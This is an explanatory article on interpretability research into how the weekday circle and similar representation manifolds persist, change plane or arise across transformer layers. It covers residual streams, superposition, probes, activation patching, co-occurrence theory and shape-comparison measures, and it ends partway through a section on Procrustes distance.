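# How Interpretable Shapes Such as the Weekday Circle Persist, Sharpen or Appear Across the Layers of a Transformer

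## Layers, the residual stream and the weekday circle

A representation manifold is a curve or surface in a neural network's internal states along which the values of one concept lie in order. The best-known case in language models is the weekday circle. When a model such as GPT-2 or Mistral 7B processes the names of the days, its internal states for them lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, were to their knowledge the first to find such a circle in a large language model that nobody had trained to produce one. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, call it the canonical example of a concept stored as a shape. In this literature, "weekday" includes Saturday and Sunday.

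A language model builds its internal states in steps called layers. A circle at layer 20 might be the one from layer 5 carried along unchanged, a cleaner version of it, or a new one that some layer in between built for another purpose. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how layers pass information on.

### How a transformer updates its states

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position in the sequence. For each position the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, 4,096 in Mistral 7B). The vector starts as a learned code for the token and then passes through the layers, each of which contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can receive information from the vector at "Monday".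 In the models discussed here, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

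Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each block adds a vector to the current state at each token position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one position after layer $\ell$ a hidden state, $h_\ell$. A hidden state is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks up to that layer have added at that position.

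No term in the sum fades by itself. If an early block adds (0, 2) to a state of (3, 0), giving (3, 2), the (0, 2) is still part of the sum thirty layers later unless another block cancels it by adding (0, −2). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also saw hints that some components delete earlier terms, including MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

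However, a vector can stay in the sum and still become a smaller part of it. The equations above leave out a normalisation step, which rescales the state to a standard length before each block reads it, so a vector's size in the block's input depends on its share of the whole state. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every write has length 1 and the writes point in unrelated directions, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ writes. Suppose a block writes a circle of radius 1 early on. After four writes, the stream is about 2 long and the circle's radius is half of that. After 64 writes, two for each of 32 layers, the stream is about 8 long and the radius is an eighth of that, even though the circle itself has not changed. The stream grows faster when writes point partly along its existing direction, as *Scaling Adaptive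 Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains.

Real models do not follow the simple case exactly. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the writes in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. The stream grew rapidly with depth, and the size of each layer's write relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle of the network. They also computed the cosine similarity between each write and the stream it joins, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The values were briefly positive in the early layers, then tended to be negative through the rest of the first half of the network, which they interpret as erasing. From the middle on, the values were positive, which suggests that later layers strengthen what is already there. These are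 averages over whole vectors, so they do not show what happens to any one circle. Csordás and colleagues add that this measure would make a layer that erases one thing and writes something new at right angles look as if it had only erased.

### Features, directions and superposition

To interpret a list of 4,096 numbers, a reader needs it split into meaningful parts. Interpretability researchers call these parts features. A feature is a property of the input that the hidden state encodes. The most common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction. If $v$ is the direction for "this text is French", a state that contains $2v$ belongs to very French text, and projecting the state onto $v$ recovers the 2. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

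A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. It causes interference, since turning on one feature also registers faintly on others. One of their small networks had to fit five features into two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, training spread the five directions out as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm because two features are seldom on together.

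The pentagon's five features were unrelated, and their order around the ring had no meaning. Packing alone can produce regular spacing, so a circle isn't enough to show that features are related. The weekday circle is interesting because its days are in calendar order.

A single direction spans only a line, so a circle needs a plane. Lines and planes through the origin are subspaces, or flat slices of the larger space. Much of the work on weekdays is finding the right plane among thousands of dimensions, then checking whether the days still lie in that plane a few layers later.

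### Components, probes and patches

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Jeffrey Elman applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as early as 1991. Suppose that hidden states had only three coordinates. Two of them place each day on a circle of radius 1, and the third, for style, is +3 in formal text and −3 in casual text. The style coordinate has a variance of 9, and the other two have a variance of ½ each. PCA then returns style as the first component, with 90 per cent of the variance, and the circle as the second and third, with 5 per cent each. A plot of the first two components therefore shows two stripes instead of a circle.

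Something close to this happens in practice. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short sentences that paired a clock time with a day and took the hidden states at the day's token. The first component varied with the clock time, and the weekday circle lay in the second and third.

To build a linear probe, the researcher chooses a target in advance and fits a linear map from hidden states to it. For a circular probe, the target for day number $k$, counting from Monday as 0, is the point $(\cos 2\pi k/7,\ \sin 2\pi k/7)$. This gives (1, 0) for Monday, (0.62, 0.78) for Tuesday and (−0.22, 0.97) for Wednesday. In the three-coordinate example, the best probe gives the style coordinate a weight of zero and copies the other two, so it recovers the circle even though the circle accounts for only a tenth of the variance.

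A linear probe on all 4,096 dimensions can produce a circle even when the hidden states contain none. If the seven days pointed in seven linearly independent directions, some linear map would still send them to a perfect circle, because a linear map can send independent vectors to any chosen points. Testing on new sentences would not reveal the mistake as long as each day kept its own direction. Engels and colleagues limit this kind of overfitting by reducing the hidden states to their first five principal components before fitting the probe.

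PCA and probes describe what a hidden state contains, while activation patching tests whether the rest of the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and it applies directly to weekdays. We run the model on "Two days from Thursday is" and save the hidden state at "Thursday" after some layer. We then run it on "Two days from Monday is", but replace the state at "Monday" with the saved one. Suppose the logit for Wednesday was 4 points above the logit for Saturday before the patch and is 3 points below it afterwards. The patch has moved the difference by 7 points, so the overwritten state evidently carried the named day. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) favours swaps that leave both prompts looking like ordinary input, as swapping one weekday for another does.

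The conclusion depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose the first prompt is "Two days from Monday is", with the answer Wednesday, and the second is "Five days from Thursday is", with the answer Tuesday. Patching Monday's state into the second prompt should give Saturday, five days from Monday, so the named day alone is not sufficient to restore Wednesday. Patching Thursday's state into the first prompt should also give Saturday, two days from Thursday, so the named day is necessary for the answer Wednesday. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

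### The circle as a two-dimensional feature

Engels and colleagues found their first circles in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. They grouped related directions and plotted what each group contributed. In one group, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle. Two other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. The circles again lay mostly in the second and third principal components. The first component was a kind of intensity that set the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

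A picture in a plane does not yet prove that the days form a two-dimensional feature. Any two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane when someone plots them against each other. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a definition. For them a feature is a function that gives every input on which it is active a point in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in either of these ways:

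- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of place names. They call such a feature separable.
- The parts never occur together, and one of them has fewer dimensions than the whole. A set of markers for the language of the current word, only one of which can be on at a time, is of this kind. They call it a mixture.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it. A full circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other however the axes are turned, and because no straight line contains more than a small fraction of its points. As an example of this dependence, a point on a circle of radius 1 with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.

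Seven exact points are strictly a mixture under this definition, because a line through any two of them holds two-sevenths of the data. Since real data are noisy, Engels and colleagues instead score features by degree. One score measures how much information one part of the feature carries about the other, at the rotation that minimizes it, and the other measures how much of the data a single line can capture. On the two scores combined, the weekday group ranked ninth of 1,000 groups in GPT-2. They also note that a circle with points between the days would score better than one with seven clusters.

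They revise the superposition hypothesis to allow features with more than one dimension. A hidden state is now a sum $\sum_i V_i f_i$, where each $f_i$ is a low-dimensional irreducible feature and each matrix $V_i$ places it in its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. The space can still hold exponentially many features, but the number guaranteed to fit falls quickly as the features gain dimensions. For planes, the exponent is at most a quarter of what it is for lines. They take this as a reason to expect models to use extra dimensions only for concepts that need them. The gap between their lower and upper bounds is wide, so the argument is suggestive at best.

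Engels, Michaud and colleagues narrowed their paper's title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* for the 2025 ICLR conference. The new title fits the finding better because it no longer suggests that the circle is nonlinear as such. The circle lies in a flat plane that a linear map can read, so it contradicts only the idea that every feature is a single direction.

### Two days from Monday

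To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The three variables are the named day (Monday), the offset (two) and the answer (Wednesday). Seven named days and offsets from one to seven make 49 prompts. On a circle, adding days is a rotation. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so an offset of two rotates Monday's point by about 103 degrees, to Wednesday. Only interventions can show whether a model computes the answer this way.

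Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered 8, one more than expected from guessing among the seven days. Yet GPT-2 has the circle, so finding one in a model is not evidence that the model can calculate with it. Mistral made no errors at offsets of one and two but failed all seven prompts with an offset of seven, where the answer is the named day itself. Mistral and Llama had only trivial accuracy on bare arithmetic prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which are the same sums without the weekdays.

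A circle can appear at two places in the prompt. The input circle represents the named day and appears at that day's own token, here "Monday". Engels and colleagues could see it in the top two principal components at many, but not all, layers of Mistral and Llama. The answer circle represents the day the model must output and appears at the last token of the prompt, here "is". It is harder to see because the leading components at that token show no circle for the answer. In Mistral, one appeared at layer 25 only after Engels and colleagues had subtracted everything that the named day and the offset could account for.

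The residual stream alone cannot carry the input circle to the last token, because a vector persists only at the position where a block wrote it. An attention head has to copy the named day from "Monday" to "is". The head multiplies what it reads by its own matrices, so it may well write the day in a different plane. Patching results from Engels and colleagues place this copying at about layers 15 to 17. The MLP blocks at the last token then still have to compute Wednesday from Monday. The states at "Monday" also contain more than the named day. The word "Two" comes earlier in the prompt, so the offset can already be present at the day's token, and it accounts for much of the straight-line structure in the plots.

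The weekday circle may stay in the same plane from the early layers to the output, or different circles may appear at different layers and tokens. At a single token position, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a circle persists by default, and one that shrinks, turns or vanishes needs an explanation. There is no such default between positions, where two circles may share only the order of the days.

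Researchers often give depth as a fraction so that they can compare models with different numbers of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have 32, so layer 7 is past the middle of GPT-2 small but less than a quarter of the way through Mistral. Gupta and colleagues take their late measurements at 87.5 per cent of depth, which is layer 28 in Llama and Mistral and layer 42 in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. There is some evidence that the fraction is the right unit. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of a smaller Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, independently trained one, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth.

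Relative depth is only a rough basis for comparing studies. Engels and colleagues found weekday circles 58 per cent of the way through GPT-2 small and 25 per cent of the way through Mistral, but those were the layers they searched, and the circle need not begin or peak there. Studies also number layers differently. Barez and colleagues use $h_\ell$ for the state that leaves layer $\ell$, while Csordás and colleagues use it for the state that enters that layer, so a one-layer difference between two studies may only reflect their notation.

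## Why weekdays form a circle: explanations from language statistics

The best-developed explanation of the weekday circle is that it comes from how often the names of the days occur near one another in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. A word embedding model such as word2vec gives each word a single vector, learned only from how often words occur near one another. It has no layers and does not adjust the vectors to context, so any shape among them has to come from those counts.

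### From word counts to waves

Let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the frequencies of two words, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which they occur close together. For unrelated words, $P_{ij}$ equals $P_iP_j$. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this as

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

The value is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for words that appear together twice that often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec in effect fits vectors so that their inner products match this table. If the vectors have enough dimensions and the table has no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of the vectors for Monday and Tuesday equals the entry for that pair.

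The main assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two words depends only on how far apart they are. For weekdays, Monday and Wednesday would be as similar as Saturday and Monday. No two weekdays are more than three days apart, because Friday, for example, is four days after one Monday but three days before the next. The 49 entries therefore reduce to four numbers, $c_0$ to $c_3$, one for each distance. Each row is the one above it shifted by one place, which makes the table a circulant matrix.

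The main axes of a circulant matrix are always waves. Number the days $j = 0$ to $6$, let $\theta_k = 2\pi k/7$, and take the wave $v_j = \cos(\theta_k j)$, which goes through $k$ full cycles in a week. When the matrix multiplies this wave, the entry for day $j$ collects $c_d$ times the wave's value $d$ days ahead and $c_d$ times its value $d$ days back. Since $\cos\theta(j+d) + \cos\theta(j-d) = 2\cos\theta d\,\cos\theta j$, the result is

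$$(Mv)_j = \lambda_k v_j, \qquad \lambda_k = c_0 + 2c_1\cos\theta_k + 2c_2\cos 2\theta_k + 2c_3\cos 3\theta_k.$$

The matrix returns the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue. The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue, and the two together span a plane. PCA on the seven vectors finds exactly these axes, with variances proportional to the eigenvalues. The case $k=0$ is a constant, which PCA removes when it subtracts the mean. That leaves three planes, for $k = 1$, 2 and 3. In each of them, day $j$ lies at

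$$\sqrt{2\lambda_k/7}\;\bigl(\cos\theta_k j,\ \sin\theta_k j\bigr).$$

All three planes therefore contain a ring of seven evenly spaced points, but only the slowest wave, $k=1$, puts them in calendar order. Suppose the similarities are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Wave | Angle between successive days | Order around the ring | Eigenvalue | Share of centred variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
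| $k=1$ | 51° | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun | 1.35 | 61.6% |
| $k=2$ | 103° | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu | 0.54 | 24.6% |
| $k=3$ | 154° | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed | 0.30 | 13.8% |

The weekday circle accounts for about 62 per cent of the variance, so it appears in a plot of the first two principal components. If every pair of different days were equally similar, all three eigenvalues would be equal and each plane would account for a third of the variance. PCA would then be no more likely to show the calendar order than any other.

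Similarity falls with distance, which favours the slow wave that produces the calendar circle. Symmetry alone doesn't put that circle first. If the similarities at distances 1, 2 and 3 were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the largest eigenvalue would be 1.22, for $k=2$, and the plot would show Monday next to Friday and Thursday. For months in Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found a roughly exponential fall. An exponential fall always gives slower waves larger eigenvalues. Their fit failed for $c_0$, the similarity of a month to itself, but changing $c_0$ adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it changes their shares but not their order. With $c_0 = 2$ in the earlier example, the circle's share would be only 45 per cent.

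### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues tested months, the years 1700 to 2020 and the US states, but not weekdays. Months formed the predicted circle both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Real text does not follow the symmetry exactly, so the embeddings for years have kinks around the two world wars, and "May" sits off the circle because it is also a verb. Weekends may disturb the weekday pattern in a similar way.

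When Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the co-occurrence table to zero, the months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order because other words supplied the missing information. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The deletion has little effect because it changes only 144 entries, while the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. A weekday circle would be equally robust only if many words were tied to particular days, which is less obvious than for seasons.

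Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month analysis on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The distance between two months alone accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in their table. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual ones, against 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. They also extended the theory to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. The extended theory predicts that stars and constellations lie on a sphere, with faster waves in further dimensions, and they found this pattern in the hidden states of five of the seven language models they examined. This is good evidence that the theory applies beyond word embeddings, but Storan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only word embeddings and that applying them to a language model's hidden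 states is an empirical premise.

### Correlated features in a crowded space

The pentagon in the toy models of superposition came from packing unrelated features into too few dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, asked what happens when the features are correlated, as words are. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros marking which words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia. If $w_i$ is the direction for word $i$ and $f_i$ is its one or zero, the reconstruction is

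$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Bigr),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $b_i$ is a constant.

The sum over other words is the interference. It is noise that the network has to suppress when the features are unrelated, but it can help when they are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, so "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually correct. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, which has a further advantage. When a passage lists all the months, their contributions nearly cancel, so they hardly affect the estimate for "Christmas".

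This circle depends on the model having too few dimensions for its features. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, each feature pointed opposite another, and with twelve, each had its own direction at right angles to the rest. Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022. Their models gave correlated features separate directions where possible, placed them close together when there were too few dimensions for that, and merged them when dimensions were scarcest.

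In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, extra dimensions do not remove the circle, because word2vec is trained to match the co-occurrence table, which contains the circle however many dimensions are available. An autoencoder is trained only to reproduce its input, and with enough dimensions it does this best by using directions at right angles. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) summarises work in which this task, too, produces similar representations for contexts with similar continuations. Word2vec is therefore the closer comparison, although language models are also short of dimensions.

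### Distances along the curve

If co-occurrence sets the similarities, distances in activation space should correspond to distances in the concept. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) made this precise in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates and the number of days separating them. They assume that each value has its own point on the manifold, that this mapping is continuous, and that the cosine similarity for nearby values is a function $g$ of their squared distance $d^2$.

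For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, $g(d^2)$. When $d$ is small, $g(d^2)$ is about $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, so a short step of length $d$ in the concept becomes a step of length about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$ on the manifold. A path's length is the sum of its short steps, so the length of every path along the manifold is the length of the matching path in the concept times one fixed scale factor. Straight-line distances need not match, because the manifold can bend.

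Modell and colleagues tested this on OpenAI text embeddings of calendar dates and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two path lengths. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, differences in years fitted poorly because recent years were represented further apart. The correlation was 0.99 when they instead used the logarithm of the number of years before 2019. They chose this scale after seeing the poor fit, so this result is weaker evidence than the one for dates. The theorem applies to weekdays only if the concept includes the times in between, because seven separate days have no paths between them.

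In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the weekday loop also bends through a third component, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show. The wave theory gives a reason to expect this bend, since the third component should belong to the $k=2$ wave. The bend may also help a linear readout distinguish one day from the others. On the circle alone, a readout that scores Wednesday at 1 scores Tuesday and Thursday at 0.62. If it could draw equally on all three planes, it would score all six other days at −0.17. Modell and colleagues argue more generally that a curve through more dimensions lets linear maps compute more functions of the concept.

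### What the theory implies about depth

A word embedding corresponds most closely to the vector that a transformer gives each token before its first layer. Some evidence suggests that co-occurrence shapes these vectors too. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) expresses a transformer's weights early in training through statistics such as how often one token follows another. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports that in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, the geometry of the token embeddings at first reflected mainly which tokens came next, and that other statistics influenced it later in training.

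The input circle should therefore be available at the day's own token from the first layers, before attention has added any context. The residual stream keeps earlier information by default, so a circle in layer 7 or 8 could be the same input circle.

The theory gives each word one vector and doesn't model layers, so it doesn't settle whether later layers keep, sharpen or use this circle. Karkada and colleagues found a case it cannot explain. When they gave Gemma 2 2B only the name of a month, "May" stayed off the circle in every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" before the name, "May" moved towards its proper place over successive layers. Later layers can thus use context to make a circle more regular.

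The answer circle is harder to explain. In "Two days from Monday is", the starting vector at "is" is the same whichever day the prompt names, so the layers have to build the circle of answers. Contexts with similar continuations tend to have similar representations. If a model that is unsure of the answer divides its prediction between neighbouring days, this tendency gives some reason to expect the circle to follow calendar order. It does not indicate which layer builds the circle.

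### Whether an inherited circle does anything

A word2vec model has a month circle but no later layers that could compute with it. The same language statistics could give a language model a circle that its later layers don't use.

A repeating pattern in number embeddings does not guarantee that a linear classifier can read the matching property from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the token embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. These periods appeared in transformers, language models of other designs and classical word embeddings, and even in the raw frequencies of the numbers in the training text. Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A transformer scored 85 and word2vec 29. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent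 network, stayed near 0 although its period-10 signal was stronger than the transformer's.

The signal measures how far apart the averages of the ten groups are, but each group contains a hundred numbers, and in the LSTM these scatter so widely that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues leave open whether weekdays overlap in the same way. Overlap is impossible in the starting vectors, where each day is a single point, so a test would need hidden states for each day from many sentences.

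Karkada and colleagues write that representations matter because the model uses their geometry as it runs, and they cite studies of arithmetic in support. One of these, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), is awkward support for the use of a calendar circle, because it found that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August as 6 + 8 = 14 and only then turns 14 into February, using number features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Karkada and colleagues also suggest treating the origin of shapes and their use as two related research programmes, and their own experiments address the origin.

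Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of circle. Some arise among features that mark the presence of something, such as the word "January", and reflect which features occur together. Others arise because a network uses a quantity, such as an angle, in a calculation. They trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, using data in which no two numbers were correlated, and a circle still formed. Accuracy was 94 per cent when they kept only the sine and cosine directions of the network's embeddings, and 3 per cent when they removed those directions. They propose telling the two kinds apart by checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data, as the month circle does.

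That check can identify where a circle came from, but even if the circle began as a by-product of the text, later layers could still learn to use it in a calculation. Prieto and colleagues leave such mixed cases in real language models to future work.

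## What it means for a circle to persist, and how it is measured

A claim that the weekday circle persists from layer 5 to layer 20 can mean four different things:

- The day is still readable, so some map from the hidden state gives back the right day.
- The seven points keep their shape. They still form a ring in calendar order, although the ring may have turned or changed size.
- The circle lies in the same plane, so the same two directions pick it out at both layers.
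- Later layers still use the circle, so moving a state from Monday's place to Thursday's changes the output to match.

A classifier can identify the day from a model's activations even when the days don't form a circle. If the seven days point in seven unrelated directions, the classifier can be right every time, although Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Llama 3.1 8B may come close to this when it works out a date. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that patching a small learned subspace at the last token, just after layer 18, was enough to set the answer, but circular probes could not reliably find a ring of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25.

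The shape can also survive in a different plane. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found this with curves instead of circles. They sorted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B by quantities such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the averages formed ordered curves. They then compared the curves from the original model reading web text with those from the assistant version reading its own replies. For six of eight quantities, the curves had similar shapes, with scores of at least 0.79 out of 1, but the cosine similarity between matching points was slightly negative. Elsewhere, the paper gives a range of only 0.2 to 0.5 for the shape score, so the change of direction is better established than the preservation of shape.

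Finally, a circle can remain at a token after the model has stopped using it. Once attention has copied the named day from "Monday" to the last token, the circle at "Monday" may stay in the residual stream even though later layers no longer read it. When Gupta and colleagues moved Llama's state at the day's token to another day's place, the answer changed to match about 70 per cent of the time through layer 14 but never by layer 22, although the day was still readable at that token.

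Later layers may use a circle that has moved to a new plane if their weights read from that plane, so a change of plane does not show that the circle is unused.

### A tilted circle

A small example separates shape from position. Suppose that hidden states have four coordinates, along directions $e_1$ to $e_4$, and that at an early layer the days lie on a circle in the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$. With $\alpha_k = 2\pi k/7$, day $k$ is at

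$$h_k = (\cos\alpha_k,\ \sin\alpha_k,\ 0,\ 0).$$

By a later layer the circle has tilted by an angle $\varphi$ into the other two dimensions:

$$h'_k = (\cos\varphi\cos\alpha_k,\ \cos\varphi\sin\alpha_k,\ \sin\varphi\cos\alpha_k,\ \sin\varphi\sin\alpha_k).$$

The inner product of days $j$ and $k$ is now $(\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi)\cos(\alpha_j-\alpha_k)$, which equals $\cos(\alpha_j-\alpha_k)$, as before. Every distance between days is therefore unchanged, and any measure that depends only on distances gives a perfect score. A new probe fitted at the later layer also recovers the original circle perfectly. It multiplies the first coordinate by $\cos\varphi$ and the third by $\sin\varphi$ and adds the results, then does the same with the second and fourth.

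A probe frozen at the early layer copies the first two coordinates. At the later layer it reads a circle of radius $\cos\varphi$, which is 0.87 at 30 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. The days are still in the right order at 60 degrees, so without noise the nearest day on the circle is the correct one. If each coordinate carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, picking the nearest day succeeds about 97 per cent of the time at full radius and about 72 per cent at half radius.

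In a residual stream, the blocks between the two layers must add the difference between the layers' states. To tilt a circle of radius 1 by 60 degrees without changing its size, they must add a circle of radius 0.87 in the new plane and cancel half of the old one. They could also leave the old circle unchanged and add one of radius 1.73 in the new plane. The combined circle is again tilted by 60 degrees, but its radius is 2, and a frozen probe applied to the raw states still reads a radius of 1. The probe reads 0.5 only if the researcher rescales the states so that the combined circle has radius 1. Each block normalises its input, so the rescaled reading is closer to what the next block receives.

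### Probe error

Engels and colleagues fit their circular probe $P_a$ at layer $a$ by minimising the squared distance between its output and each day's target $y_i$ on the unit circle. Averaged over $n$ hidden states $h_i^{(a)}$, the error is

$$E_a = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert P_a h_i^{(a)} - y_i\bigr\rVert^2.$$

An error of 0 is perfect, and always guessing the circle's centre gives an error of 1. A low error shows that the day is readable, but it is weak evidence about shape, as the earlier case of seven independent directions showed, and it is weaker when the probe uses more dimensions. If the seven day averages are scattered at random in $k$ dimensions around a common centre, the best probe captures an average of $k/6$ of the variation in the targets, whatever order the researcher assigns to the days. That is a third for two dimensions and five-sixths for the five principal components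 that Engels and colleagues keep, which gives an error of about 0.17. The five components of real states also describe things other than the day, which lowers that fraction, so the practical baseline is the error after shuffling the day labels and refitting the probe. Engels and colleagues used their probe to choose a plane for interventions, which provide stronger evidence than the probe's error.

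A stricter test would leave out a whole day. If the days form a real circle, a probe fitted to the other six places the seventh in the gap between its neighbours, but if the days point in unrelated directions, the seventh lands near the centre.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, built a relative of the circular probe that compares rival shapes. The researcher first states the distances $d_{ij}$ that a shape implies. For a unit circle these are straight-line distances, so two days that are $m$ steps apart should be $2\sin(\pi m/7)$ apart. The method fits a linear map $W$ to reproduce them and then computes the stress on states $x_i$ that it did not see in fitting:

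$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\bigl(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

Lower stress means a better fit, and the same states can be scored as a circle, a line or a set of unordered clusters. Tiblias and colleagues warn that different shapes often have nearly equal stress. They accept a shape only if it outperforms every alternative in repeated cross-validation and a significance test.

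### Measures of shape

The other shape measures start from the average hidden state of each day and do not fit a map to the calendar. Subtracting the mean of these seven averages from each one gives the seven rows of a matrix, $X_a$ at layer $a$ and $X_b$ at layer $b$.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares tables of distances. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, used it to find out whether a prompt that declares a new order for the weekdays changes the arrangement of the model's states. For rows $x_j$ and $x_k$ they calculate

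$$D_{jk} = 1-\cos(x_j,x_k), \qquad T_{jk} = \min(|j-k|,\ 7-|j-k|).$$

The RSA score is the rank correlation between $D$ and the template $T$ over the 21 pairs of days. To compare two layers, a researcher replaces $T$ with the other layer's $D$. Because RSA uses only ranks, the score can be perfect even when the circle is very weak. For example, if the days have similarities of 1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3, RSA is 1. Yet the plane with the calendar circle holds only 34 per cent of the variance, slightly more than the third it would hold if all the days were equally similar.

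Procrustes distance compares the positions themselves. After scaling both matrices to a total squared length of 1, it finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings one closest to the other:

$$d^2 = \min_{R^\top R = I}\lVert X_aR - X_b\rVert_F^2.$$

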